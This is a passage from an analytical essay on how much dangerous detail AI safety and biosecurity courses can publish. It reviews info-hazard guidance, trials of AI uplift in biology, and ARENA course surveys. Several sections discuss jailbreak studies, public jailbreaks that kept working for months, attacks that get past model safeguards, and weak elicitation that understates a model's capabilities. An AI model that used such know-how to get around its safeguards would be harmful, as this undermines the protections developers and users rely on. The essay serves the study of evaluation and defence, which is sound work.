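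The clause on publication is much weaker. If a journal asks authors to declare this kind of research in their cover letters, the authors must say what precautions they took, what their funder required to limit information risks, and whether their institution reviewed the work. Journals "should consider" setting up review procedures, and editors "could consider" stricter scrutiny than ordinary peer review. The policy gives nobody the power to stop a paper. A funder can do somewhat more. A project's safeguards may include telling the publisher about the work before submitting a manuscript, and an approved plan becomes a condition of the grant.

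The policy exempts most purely computational work. Researchers may build models and software, and may even design new biological agents on a computer, as long as no country, institution or person of concern takes part. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. OSTP is to set up an interagency group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* notes that the administration chose monitoring over a ban on funding. The exemption treats a design as less dangerous than an organism. That is true when the design is finished, but other people can later copy the design and use it to make the organism.

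So the policy does not cover a lecturer who explains the ferret experiments to a class, because explaining an experiment is not research with a biological agent. An AI course that tests a chatbot's knowledge of virology is even further outside its scope. One sentence might apply to university teaching material: institutions that receive federal life-science money "will avoid public release of information compromising national security". That sentence appears in a paragraph about overseeing research, and the policy does not define such information.

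Where the policy mentions education, it calls for more of it. Each institution must create training on dangerous gain-of-function research by mid-January 2027 and make it compulsory every year. The policy leaves the content to the institutions, so they will have to decide how to explain seven kinds of dangerous experiment without giving useful instructions for carrying them out.

### Two laws that apply to teaching

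The policy does not change US export controls, which can apply inside a classroom. Under the Export Administration Regulations, explaining controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States can count as an export. Without an exception, a professor with foreign students might need a licence to give some lectures. The regulations therefore exclude information and software released "by instruction in a catalog course or associated teaching laboratory" of an academic institution. They also exclude published information, meaning information available to the public without limits on passing it on. Posting on a public website counts as publication. The separate regulations for military technology have a narrower teaching exception, which covers only general principles commonly taught in schools and universities.

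A Harvard course can rely on the classroom exclusion. ARENA and BlueDot Impact are not academic institutions in the ordinary sense, but whatever they put on the open web counts as published. Material that a course shares only with vetted people may be neither published nor part of a university's catalogue, so sending it to a foreign participant could require a licence if the subject is controlled. Most AI safety material is not controlled, but a file of biological test questions might be. An author who restricts that file out of caution could therefore take on a legal duty that posting it publicly would avoid.

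The other law, section 842(p) of title 18 of the US Code, is a criminal statute that Congress passed in 1999. It covers teaching people to make or use explosives, destructive devices and weapons of mass destruction, including weapons that use a biological agent or toxin, and distributing information about how to make or use them, "in whole or in part". It is a crime to teach or distribute this information with the intent that someone use it for a federal crime of violence, or to give it to a particular person while knowing that this person intends to use it for such a crime. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

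Neither offence depends on how detailed the information is. A teacher who recklessly posts something for strangers, with no criminal purpose and no knowledge of any reader's plans, commits neither. A discussion leader who goes on helping a participant after hearing of a planned attack may well commit the second, even if the help comes from a library book. This makes sense in criminal law, because otherwise chemistry teachers and novelists would have to worry about prosecution. But it makes the statute of little use to someone deciding what to put in an open course, since a well-meaning author with unknown readers will nearly always comply with it, whether the material is at level 1 or level 5.

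### What BlueDot asks of its participants

*Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* (Bakerlee and Alexanian, 2024) is for facilitators and participants in discussion groups, many of whom are new to the subject. BlueDot Impact adapted it for its course on pandemics. Bakerlee and Alexanian call it a work in progress, not an official policy. It covers what people say to each other more than what the course publishes.

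The first recommendation is not to brainstorm new ways of causing harm with biology. Groups should use well-known historical cases where they can, and should spend their time on defences that work against many threats, such as better indoor air quality. Because of the unilateralist's curse, participants should ask others, preferably people with more experience, before they act on their own by publishing a blog post or organising a hackathon.

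The guidance also has a list of topics that seem safe. It includes one of the two bird flu papers, the mousepox experiment and the synthesis of horsepox, so a newcomer may discuss the field's most famous controversies. For some subjects, it says where a safe conversation would become a risky one:

| Generally safe to discuss | Information hazard |
|---|---|
| An imaginary virus that kills 99 per cent of the people it infects and is as contagious as measles | How the biology of such a virus might work |
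| Some companies that make DNA to order do not screen their orders properly | A list of those companies |
| Someone could in theory design a weapon to target a particular person or group | Specific mechanisms for doing so |
| How well chatbots can inform people about classic biological weapons, and public methods of measuring this | Chatbots' ability to come up with new biological weapons |

On the five-level scale, the line for new threats falls at about level 1, which means people may say that a danger exists but should not discuss how it works. For AI safeguards, the largest increase in risk probably comes later, between levels 3 and 4. Bakerlee and Alexanian suggest a reason for the difference. People can usually patch a software flaw with some effort, while fixing a specific weakness in a biological system is often "vastly harder". Discussing a chatbot's weakness in class may therefore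 help its developer repair it, while thinking of a new weakness in the human immune system probably helps nobody.

They make a similar point about AI directly. As of March 2024, they considered the published red teaming of AI models for biological misuse fairly responsible, because it could lead developers to improve their safeguards and it tested whether models made known kinds of misuse easier, without searching for new ones. They add that such studies take place in a very different setting from a discussion group. An alignment course that copied the biosecurity rules in full would therefore be stricter about AI than the people who wrote the rules.

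If a conversation goes wrong, facilitators can interrupt, and the guidance recommends telling the group at the outset that anyone may do so. They can also steer the group back to a historical case or the imaginary virus. If an objection would itself draw attention to the dangerous idea, they can change the subject without giving a reason. They can also speak to the person afterwards, or leave it alone. The guidance recommends patience with other people's mistakes, and its writers expect to make some themselves.

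The guidance supports this caution with a calculation about a hypothetical design for a new biological weapon. The design accounts for 5 per cent of catastrophic biological risk over the next 30 years and would become widely known in ten years anyway. Publicising it today would expose the world to it for all 30 years instead of 20, an increase of half. Bakerlee and Alexanian conclude that this could add 2.5 percentage points to the total risk of a global catastrophe.

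That figure is too high even on the example's own assumptions. If the design makes up 5 per cent of the risk, increasing its share by half raises the total by 2.5 per cent of its original size, which is much less than 2.5 percentage points. If the total risk were 4 per cent over 30 years, early publicity would raise it to 4.1 per cent. The figure would be correct only if the design alone had a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The example also leaves out what defenders might do with ten years' warning. A tenth of a percentage point is still a large increase in the risk of a global catastrophe, so the argument for keeping quiet about a new design holds up. The argument is much weaker for ordinary course material, which isn't new and accounts for far less than a twentieth of the world's biological risk.

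### Teaching with invented cases

*Biosecurity & Bioethics Education Resource* (Olsen and Lee, 2025) is a set of lesson plans written for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a US organisation of researchers who modify living things. Olsen and Lee knew of no required biosecurity class for general life-science students at American universities, and wanted something that a teacher could fit into an existing course. The resource includes plans for a single class, a journal club and a workshop, all based on fictional case studies. Olsen and Lee say that the names, places and pathogens are invented, but that the case studies borrow elements from real events.

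In the first case, a researcher called Ariana collects data on how different types of flu virus spread. She trains a machine-learning model to predict which types the yearly vaccine should cover. The model works well, but it also identifies several uncommon types that could be worse than those behind past epidemics. She and her supervisor worry that someone could use the model and data to build a more harmful virus. Students spend about ten minutes reading the case and half an hour discussing whether the work is dual-use, whether gain-of-function research is inherently bad, and what scientists and journals owe the public when public money has paid for a model.

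The case is partly fictional. It names two real flu subtypes that commonly infect people, but never says which uncommon types the model picked out or how it found them. Students do not need these details, because they are practising a decision about publication, and Ariana's dilemma would be the same whichever types the model had picked. The imaginary virus in the BlueDot guidance also lets students think through the problem without the biological details.

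Invented cases teach judgement better than technique. A student can learn from Ariana when to worry about releasing a model, but not how to test one. The paper acknowledges this limit and says that the cases "are not intended to create experts". A course in AI evaluation aims to teach a skill, so its students need something to practise on, such as ARENA's Wikipedia game.

The homework goes further than the fiction. Graduate students use a published framework for analysing security hazards to work out how someone could misuse their own research, and may present the result to their classmates. This looks very close to what Bakerlee and Alexanian advise against. The difference may be that a graduate researcher already has the knowledge and can change the project or decide not to publish part of it, whereas members of a reading group who think up a new threat can rarely do anything about it.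 Even so, a teacher using this exercise would be wise to read the written versions before anyone presents.

### The cost to newcomers

The most serious objection to the BlueDot guidance's rules appears in its own FAQ: how can people meet biosecurity challenges if norms against exploring and sharing ideas stunt their thinking? Bakerlee and Alexanian reply, "Agreed, it's awful," and concede that caution about information hazards makes coordination harder, limits original thinking, and leaves newcomers struggling to work out what is going on.

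This harms newcomers most. Experienced people have had years of private conversations about the threats that worry them, and they can call a colleague. Someone taking a first course hears that certain dangers are serious and that it is impolite to go into details. When a facilitator quietly changes the subject, the newcomer may not realize there is a rule, and so cannot learn it or argue with it.

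The rules can also make mistakes harder to correct. If an expert says that a threat is grave but that the reasons are too dangerous to share, sceptics cannot check the reasoning. In the botulinum case, secrecy about the sequence helped a false alarm last. Advice to consult senior people is sensible for any one person, but it gives a small group a good deal of influence over what everyone else may discuss, and members of that group may overlook the same things.

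Bakerlee and Alexanian reply that they worked out their own priorities mostly from historical weapons programmes and gain-of-function research, with little need to imagine new hazards. They "wager" that the details of a specific future threat rarely change what a person should work on, since the best response is often a broad defence that would have been worth building anyway. They answer the objection that somebody else will eventually reveal the idea by saying that this may happen much later. Charles Darwin thought of natural selection about 20 years before Alfred Russel Wallace did. They limit their advice to beginners, and say that the case for discussing hazards changes when a person is in a strong position to use the information to reduce the risk.

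The reply about priorities is fairly convincing for a person choosing between air filters and vaccines, but less so for someone who wants to know whether the experts have the size of the threat right, because that can depend on the details that nobody will discuss. The reply also comes from two people who already have the standing to ask. Limiting the rules to beginners helps only if beginners have some way of becoming trusted, and the guidance discourages even small, carefully chosen groups from red teaming in private. It says this is partly because vetting people is "actually really hard", and mentions Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who spied for Moscow. It asks people who still want to try to contact its authors first.

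The list of safe topics helps newcomers more than any of these arguments. Bakerlee and Alexanian wrote it so that newcomers could talk with less fear and doubt, and they checked it with experienced colleagues. Because the list is public, participants can look up whether a subject is allowed instead of guessing from a facilitator's expression, and anyone who thinks an entry is too strict or too lax can say so without revealing dangerous information.

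## How much does published detail help someone who means harm?

Bakerlee and Alexanian had to make up the figures in their calculation about a hypothetical weapon, because there was hardly any data on how much a piece of published information helps an attacker. There is a little more data now, because several teams have tested how much AI chatbots help people with biology. Some of the results are also relevant to papers, handouts and lessons.

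### Measuring uplift

Measuring uplift means comparing people who have a source with people who have only what was available before it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, divide the first group's performance by the second's:

U = performance with the source ÷ performance without it

A U of 1 means the source made no difference, and a U of 5 means people did five times as well with it as without it. Vaccaro and colleagues designed the ratio for AI models. They also want testers to run the model alone, to see whether the people added anything.

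Testers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they set a harmless task that calls for similar skills. Suppose that three groups of 100 people try such a task, with these results:

| What the group has | Passages that alarm a reviewer | People who succeed | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| The web | – | 10 | – |
| The web and a frightening article | 30 | 11 | 1.1 |
| The web and a dull guide to common mistakes | 0 | 20 | 2 |

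The article mostly repeats what people could already find, and only one more person in a hundred succeeds with it, while the guide doubles the success rate. Yet a reviewer who judged the two documents by reading them would restrict the article and pass the guide. A chatbot's answer may also look harmful but contain nothing that a web search wouldn't have found. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that red-team exercises usually stop as soon as a model produces something harmful, and rarely check what people could do with ordinary web search.

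The ratio can mislead too. A source that raises the number of successes among 1,000 people from 1 to 5 has a U of 5, while one that raises it from 400 to 600 has a U of only 1.5. Yet the first adds four successes and the second adds 200. When nobody succeeds without the source, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the source has given people a new ability. In a small trial, though, the lack of unaided successes may just be luck. If 3 per cent of people can do a task unaided, a comparison group of 20 will contain no successes more than half the time.

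Uplift on a task doesn't raise the overall danger by the same factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift from AI in the laboratory. This is a judgement, not a measurement, but it makes sense because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to avoid being caught, which better laboratory technique doesn't provide.

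### Al-Qaeda's anthrax programme

In at least one known case, terrorists worked from scientific journals. According to RAND's *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, started an anthrax programme in 2001 after studying Western biomedical books and publications. The group copied methods from articles in leading journals, built a rudimentary laboratory and began growing bacteria for a large attack, which never took place. The *Living Framework* concludes that detailed articles can give malicious people a blueprint or a motive.

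The 9/11 Commission's 2004 report describes the laboratory work more cautiously. It says al-Qaeda needed a scientist to take over its biological weapons programme and found one in Yazid Sufaat, a US-educated member of an allied group, who spent several months "attempting to cultivate anthrax" near Kandahar airport. So the journals evidently helped start the programme, but the leaders did not think reading was enough and looked for someone with training.

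The al-Qaeda case refutes the idea that terrorists never read the scientific literature. It also fits Bostrom's idea of an attention hazard, since the articles seem to have mattered at least as much for the choice of weapon as for the details. But al-Qaeda lost Kandahar at the end of 2001, so nobody knows whether a few more months would have made a difference. There is also no way to tell how far the group would have got with textbooks alone.

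### Tacit knowledge

Some scholars think al-Qaeda's failure was typical because the work depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and that written instructions do not convey, such as telling by eye whether cells are healthy. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued from the history of state and terrorist programmes that expertise and good organisation, which are hard to acquire, mattered more than access to information and materials. In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), Kathleen Vogel studied how scientists had done experiments that alarmed security officials, including the synthesis of poliovirus, and found that work that looked like following a recipe depended on craft skills.

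A published method may be most useful to people who already have the skills and of very little use to a beginner. If so, a course author could worry less about including facts and more about including practical coaching.

The most detailed recent reply comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that also tests AI models. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) object that people use “tacit knowledge” for very different things: muscle memory, knowledge divided among the members of a team, and expert judgement that could be written down but usually hasn't been. They rank laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with a supervisor and weeks without one, while diagnosing a failure that no manual covers takes years of experience. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, so a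 beginner's inexperience gives less protection than people assume.

Jia and colleagues argue that beginners can learn such skills, citing the roughly 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American universities awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students a year, some of them still at school, who enter an international competition to engineer living things. Those figures show that many people can learn laboratory work, but they are weaker evidence that someone can learn it alone and in secret, because most of those students had teachers, equipment and classmates. The distinction between kinds of skill is still useful, because "tacit knowledge" can't be a single barrier if some of it takes two weeks to learn and some takes a decade. Researchers can also test how far a beginner gets without a teacher.

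### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a randomized trial in the summer of 2025. It gave 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked on five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Active Site gave them goals and safety training, but no instructions or other teaching. It randomly assigned them to use either the web alone, including YouTube, or the web and the leading AI models, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

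Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report that AI made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did somewhat better on smaller measures. About 69 per cent of that group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

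The trial was too small to rule out a meaningful effect on the main result. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but so few people finished that the trial would have missed even a real doubling of the odds of success about two times out of three. The result still surprised specialists and experienced forecasters, who had predicted 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it.

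The group without AI is at least as interesting to a course author, because its results show what novices can do with published material and no teacher. More than half of them learned to grow cells, which experts had expected to be difficult without a mentor, and this supports Jia and colleagues. But only about one in fifteen completed the core sequence, which supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that text can only describe. If so, a video demonstration may help a novice more than a written lesson with the same information.

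The trial's success rates are probably too high, because participants did not have to buy the materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one project, as they would in real life. However, they also could not study outside the sessions, which a determined person would do. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, published one co-author's reflections on the trial. He thinks such experiments may underestimate what AI can do in practice, since many participants were slow to learn how to use it. Two in five never uploaded a picture, although the models could have used one to suggest what had gone wrong.

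### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

A later analysis changes the interpretation of one task, which required participants to choose the right pieces of DNA on a computer and then join them in the laboratory. Of the 60 people in the AI group who ordered materials, 56 seemed to have ordered the right ones, but only 12 finished the task. This had seemed to show clearly that people knew what to do but lacked the skill to do it.

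Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and chatbot conversations. Many participants had ordered both right and wrong pieces, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used a combination and a method that could have worked. If only those people count as having tested their laboratory skill, the success rate at the laboratory step rises from 21 per cent (12 out of 56) to 41 per cent (12 out of 29). Rodriguez and colleagues blame part of the failure on the models, which often gave wrong advice. They found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

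The 41 per cent may be too high. The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench, and nobody knows how the others would have done with the right materials. Even so, the analysis suggests that participants lacked accurate instructions as well as practice, and a good course provides accurate instructions. A tested answer key at level 5, or debugged code at level 4, would have spared a beginner the errors that stopped just over half of these participants before their skill at the bench mattered.

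### Novices and experts at a computer

AI helps far more when the whole task is on a screen. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some with a time limit of 13 hours. Accuracy was about 5 per cent with the web alone and a little over 17 per cent with AI. Dividing the second rate by the first gives a U of about 3.4. The paper reports a fourfold improvement because it compares odds. Four of the tests had scores from experts working without AI, and the novices with AI beat those scores on three.

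The exception among the eight sets of tasks, a long virology problem, most resembles a lesson. The researchers gave every novice the published paper that described the underlying method. People with AI scored 0.53 on average and people without it scored 0.58, which is no real difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the chatbots had less to add because the novices could read about the method instead of searching for it. If they are right, much of what a novice needs is help finding the correct source, and a reading list can provide that without describing any method.

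The evidence for this explanation is thin. Every novice had the paper, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without it. The researchers also accidentally left out a required part of the instructions for this task, and the models sometimes refused to help. It would be easy to test the paper's effect by repeating the experiment with one group that has the web and AI and another that also has the paper.

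AI developers have mostly tested people with more training. In its April 2026 report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes asking biologists with doctorates to write a full plan for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each plan for 18 errors, any one of which would make it fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 errors, significantly fewer than the six who had only the web. Nobody produced a complete plan, and the best had two fatal errors. Ten people who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. In a previous trial, people who used the still older Opus 4.5 did better, averaging 5.6, but they had four days instead of three. With groups this small, differences of an error or two may mean little.

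In Anthropic's June report on Claude Mythos 5, five teams of three non-experts had to devise a catastrophic biological scenario. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. Their impressions are weak evidence, because people tend to overrate help that feels useful. In the Active Site trial, participants who had AI came to think less of it between the second and eighth weeks, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

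Anthropic asks expert reviewers to score a model's help against what other sources provide. On the scale in its September report on Claude Mythos 5.1, zero means "no useful information beyond textbooks/simple web search" and four means rare insights that few experts could supply. Biology reviewers gave the model a median score of two, meaning it provided specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. But reviewers can disagree widely. Two chemists rated the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it zero. Anthropic also observed that people who knew how to challenge the model's advice caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward.

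These trials test writing rather than laboratory work, so they are better evidence of a course's effect on planning and understanding than of its effect on what somebody can make. Anthropic warns that even a perfect plan for the virus would be hard to carry out. The trials also suggest that errors matter less to experts than to beginners, so careful editing probably helps beginners more. A teacher would normally want to edit carefully anyway, which is one reason a harmless subject is safer than a dangerous one written up badly.

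### Published exploits

The argument from tacit knowledge is much weaker for software. Running a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, requires no manual skill and no understanding of how it works. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency. One of them exploited a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had repaired a month earlier. Many people still hadn't installed the repair in May, when the WannaCry ransomware used the same exploit to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in English hospitals.

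WannaCry was an extreme case, since few published exploits come from an intelligence agency. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş used records from 11 million computers to look for a more general pattern. They identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. After disclosure, attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times. They measured the effect of disclosing a flaw, with or without working code, and the same announcement usually tells defenders to install a repair. The increase therefore shows that attackers read what researchers publish, but not that keeping quiet would have been safer, especially for flaws that criminals were already using.

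Attackers exploit only a small share of the flaws that researchers and companies record. This doesn't show that publishing an exploit is nearly harmless, because the share could be much higher among flaws with public exploits. Suppose that attackers use 1,000 of 100,000 recorded flaws, and that 5,000 of the 100,000 have public exploits, including 500 of the 1,000 that attackers use. Attackers then use 10 per cent of the flaws with public exploits and about 0.5 per cent of the rest, although the overall share is only 1 per cent.

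Even a gap that large wouldn't prove that publication caused the attacks, because researchers and criminals both prefer flaws in popular software and would often pick the same ones independently. The low average does show that attackers are selective. A security class gives them very little if it practises on an old flaw in an obscure program, or on a program the teacher has made vulnerable on purpose, but it may give them a lot if it uses a fresh exploit for software that millions of people haven't yet updated.

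### Public jailbreaks

A jailbreak is easier to reuse than most exploits because it may be only text. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 1,405 jailbreaks that people had posted online up to the end of 2023. Five succeeded about 95 per cent of the time against the two OpenAI models then in common use, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. So a jailbreak could keep working for months after it became public. Developers have since added several layers of protection, and the success rate may be very different for current models. The study also singled out the most successful jailbreaks, so it doesn't show how long a typical one lasted.

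In *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), Google's threat intelligence team reported that government-backed hackers had tried publicly available jailbreaks on its Gemini model, without success, and had shown little sign of developing their own. This is fairly direct evidence that attackers copy published jailbreaks and that developers can block them. But Google could only report the attempts it noticed on its own service, so the report couldn't include anyone who succeeded undetected or who used a downloaded model with the safeguards removed.

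Many people may not need a jailbreak. Of the novices who used AI in Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6 per cent gave no indication of difficulty in getting past safeguards. Some may have had difficulty without indicating it, and some participants had experience in testing models. The result still suggests that, with mid-2025 models, a lesson on jailbreaks would have added little for most of them.

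Such a lesson can also add no more than the unguarded model itself provides. Active Site's participants used models without the usual filters, and Anthropic's generally used versions trained to be helpful without the normal refusals. Those trials therefore measure what a person could gain after getting past the safeguards. Suppose an unguarded model raises success on some task from 10 per cent to 14 per cent, the 1.4-fold effect that Hong and colleagues estimated. If safeguards stop half of the people who ask, 12 per cent succeed overall. Teaching everyone a perfect jailbreak would raise that to 14 per cent, a U of about 1.17. The lesson would add nothing if safeguards stopped nobody, and would give the full 1.4-fold increase if they stopped everyone. This limit rises as models improve, so an unchanged lesson can become more dangerous.

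### Lessons in elicitation

Elicitation may be a bigger concern than jailbreaks, because people often got less out of the models than the models were capable of. On one test of molecular biology, the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study scored 0.25 with AI, while the best model scored 0.49 by itself, so the novices would have done better by copying its answers. A course that taught them how to use a model well could close part of that gap, on both harmless and harmful tasks. ARENA's Wikipedia game teaches this kind of skill, though it has no hazardous content.

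It is unclear how much the teaching would help. In the Active Site trial, people who used AI more did not do significantly better at growing cells. Both groups had also taken a four-hour introduction to using AI, which included advice on writing prompts. Of all the training in these experiments, this was the closest to a lesson in elicitation, but the trial can't show how much it helped because everyone took it. The scientists who tested Claude Mythos 5.1 said they had to draw on their own expertise to ask questions that produced useful answers. That would limit how much general instruction can help someone who knows no biology.

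None of these studies measured the uplift from an alignment course, and it seems no other published study has. A laboratory trial would be expensive. METR puts the cost of Active Site's trial at $1.9 million and says it took four people more than a year. A trial of a course would also need many more participants than Active Site's, which had about 76 in each group. To have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a rise in success from 5 per cent to 10 per cent at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 580 in each group.

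A test of elicitation teaching could be much cheaper, because the Wikipedia game doesn't require a laboratory. A course could give half of its applicants the lesson and the other half the same amount of time with the web and a chatbot, then compare how well both groups handle a harmless task they haven't seen before. The comparison would measure how much the lesson adds to what people can already work out, and teachers would also learn whether the lesson works. It wouldn't measure how many people want to do harm or what else they would need.

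## What do learners gain from detail?

Alignment teachers have little direct evidence that detail helps their students, because they lack controlled trials of their lessons. They do have several arguments for including it, and surveys of people who have just finished a course. Computer security teachers have debated the same question since at least 2003 and have slightly better data.

### Underrated models

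Weak elicitation can make a model look far less capable than it is. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on real bugs from public software projects. When the model was given some relevant files and had to write a fix straight away, it fixed 1.3 per cent of the bugs. When it could use software to search the files, edit them and run the program, it fixed 12.5 per cent. An evaluator who had only the first setup would have concluded that GPT-4 Turbo could fix almost none of them.

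Tests of hacking ability show a similar but less clear pattern. In 2024 a Google DeepMind team reported that its agents solved 29 per cent of a set of hacking puzzles for secondary school students. By the end of the year a Palisade Research team had solved 95 per cent with fairly simple techniques, according to *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*. The two teams used different models, so elicitation explains only part of the rise.

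Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, points out in *Powering Up Capability Evaluations* (2024) that a model may be capable of worse behaviour than testers find by sending it inputs and reading its outputs, so errors in this kind of testing are usually underestimates. Casper's team collected 50 models whose makers had tried to suppress hazardous biological knowledge, and tried ten types of attack on them, five that worked through the model's inputs and five that altered the model itself. None of the models resisted the strongest alterations well, and several of the alterations helped predict how well a model would resist input attacks that the testers had not tried.

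The best reason to teach elicitation in some depth is to prevent false reassurance. A learner who has only heard that elicitation matters will still run a weak test, which can make a model seem safer than it is. But the skill can be taught without a dangerous subject, and the clearest before-and-after result here comes from ordinary bug fixing.

### Broken safeguards

People who build defences also need to know how defences fail. In 2024 Casper and colleagues published a method for making models more resistant to misuse, and released models trained with it. Less than a month later, researchers at Scale AI were getting harmful answers from those models fairly reliably. If they had not shared this, others might have kept trusting a defence that didn't work.

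It is less clear that knowledge of attacks leads to good defences. Casper quotes Nicholas Carlini, a well-known attack researcher, on the study of inputs designed to fool machine-learning systems: "we wrote over 9,000 papers in 10 years and got nowhere." Casper doesn't expect anyone to eliminate such failures. He thinks finding them can make them rarer, but says he works on attacks mainly to make evaluations more rigorous.

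How much detail a defender needs depends on the job. An engineer who maintains a safeguard needs the exact input that got past it, to reproduce the fault and check the repair. A student with no safeguard to maintain can do little with that input except run it. Students gain more from learning that safety training and output filters fail in different ways, and that a defence that passed its inventors' tests may fail other people's. These lessons are mostly at level 2 of the five-level scale.

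### Checking the companies' claims

AI companies test their own models and publish the results, which outsiders can't judge without knowing something about the test methods. Casper gives the example of Meta, which released its Llama 2 and Llama 3 models for anyone to download but reported safety evaluations that covered only inputs and outputs. People who download a model can alter it, so the tests left out a large part of the risk. A reader with a general idea of what people can do to a downloaded model could notice this gap without being able to do any of it themselves.

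Repeating a company's test takes much more detail. An outsider might need the model version, the number of attempts, the state of the safeguards, the code and possibly the questions, which include details at levels 4 and 5. Independent checks of alignment research are already rare, and withholding these details makes them harder. But few people are equipped to repeat a biological test, and a public lesson is an odd way to reach them. Most learners need to know which of these details to ask for, and what it means when a company leaves one out.

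Casper also thinks outside testing can influence companies through the courts. If an evaluator warns of a risk in writing and the harm then happens, the developer will find it harder to defend itself against a lawsuit. This requires competent evaluators outside the companies.

### Who gets to learn

If nobody taught these skills openly, people would mostly learn them on the job at a few AI companies. *ARENA 2.0* (McDougall and O'Rourke, 2023), a report on the second ARENA bootcamp, has some evidence that open teaching spreads these skills. It says that more than 300 people had joined an online group to study the materials remotely, and that organisers in Europe and Southeast Asia had asked about using them. Participants also said that their undergraduate courses had not covered transformers, the design behind modern language models.

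Some people who learn these skills go to work for the AI companies. Recruiters from OpenAI and Anthropic contacted ARENA just after the bootcamp ended, and one participant joined OpenAI's team for dangerous-capability evaluations. Open courses therefore train potential employees for the companies as well as outsiders who can check on them. Outsiders also lack money for computing and access to the internals of commercial models, and courses can't provide either.

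### What the course surveys measured

ARENA has published the most data on how a course affects its students. It asks participants to rate themselves out of ten before and after the programme. Its reports on the fifth, seventh and eighth rounds give these averages:

| Round | Participants | Confidence in evaluations | Confidence in designing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth | 28 | 3.9 to 7.5 | 4.2 to 9.0 |
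| Seventh | 29 | 4.5 to 7.9 | 6.4 to 9.3 |
| Eighth | 26 | 3.7 to 7.3 | 5.0 to 8.1 |

The gains are large and fairly consistent, but they are gains in confidence, which can rise without any improvement in skill. Participants may also discover halfway through a course how little they knew at the start. ARENA tried to check for these problems by asking participants how accurate their first ratings had been. In the seventh round, roughly equal numbers thought they had overestimated themselves, underestimated themselves and been about right. In the eighth, most thought they had been about right, and more thought they had underestimated themselves than overestimated. If the first ratings were too low, the true improvement is smaller than it looks.

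In 2023, McDougall and O'Rourke wrote that they wanted measures other than self-reporting, and proposed scoring final projects on criteria such as depth of understanding and good coding practice. The 2026 reports still rely mostly on surveys.

Evaluations may also be the topic for which participants least need a teacher. Participants in the eighth round estimated that they could have learned that week's material on their own in 1.3 weeks, compared with 3.3 weeks for reinforcement learning, which trains models through rewards. Only one of the 26 chose evaluations as a favourite topic. The time estimates are for people studying from ARENA's exercises, so they suggest how much the bootcamp adds to the public materials. They don't measure how much those materials add to everything else online, which is what matters for both learning and misuse.

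The career results are hard to interpret. Six people in the eighth round had full-time AI safety jobs starting within four months, but all six had received their offers before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes, two of them as a direct result of the five-week course in London.

The seven-week course in Japan provides weaker evidence. It had no coding labs, and students planned evaluations instead of running them. Tan and colleagues received survey replies from 19 of the 35 students. Sixteen said they had at least somewhat achieved the aim of reasoning about ethics and safety, and two said they had not achieved it at all. The share among all 35 could be anywhere from 46 to 91 per cent, depending on how the other 16 would have answered. Nobody tested the students before and after the course or marked their reports blind. One group's project later became a paper at a workshop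 of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, which is better evidence of skill than the survey but covers only one group of seven.

Red-teaming exercises have produced even less evidence about learning. Despite its title, *Red Teaming Generative AI in Classrooms and Beyond* (Weedon, Skeadas and Amos, 2025) describes a workshop at a conference for people who work on online safety. Participants used the organisers' instructions and example prompts to look for faults in chatbots playing a therapist and a history tutor. Weedon and colleagues report many faults, but did not measure whether participants got better at finding them.

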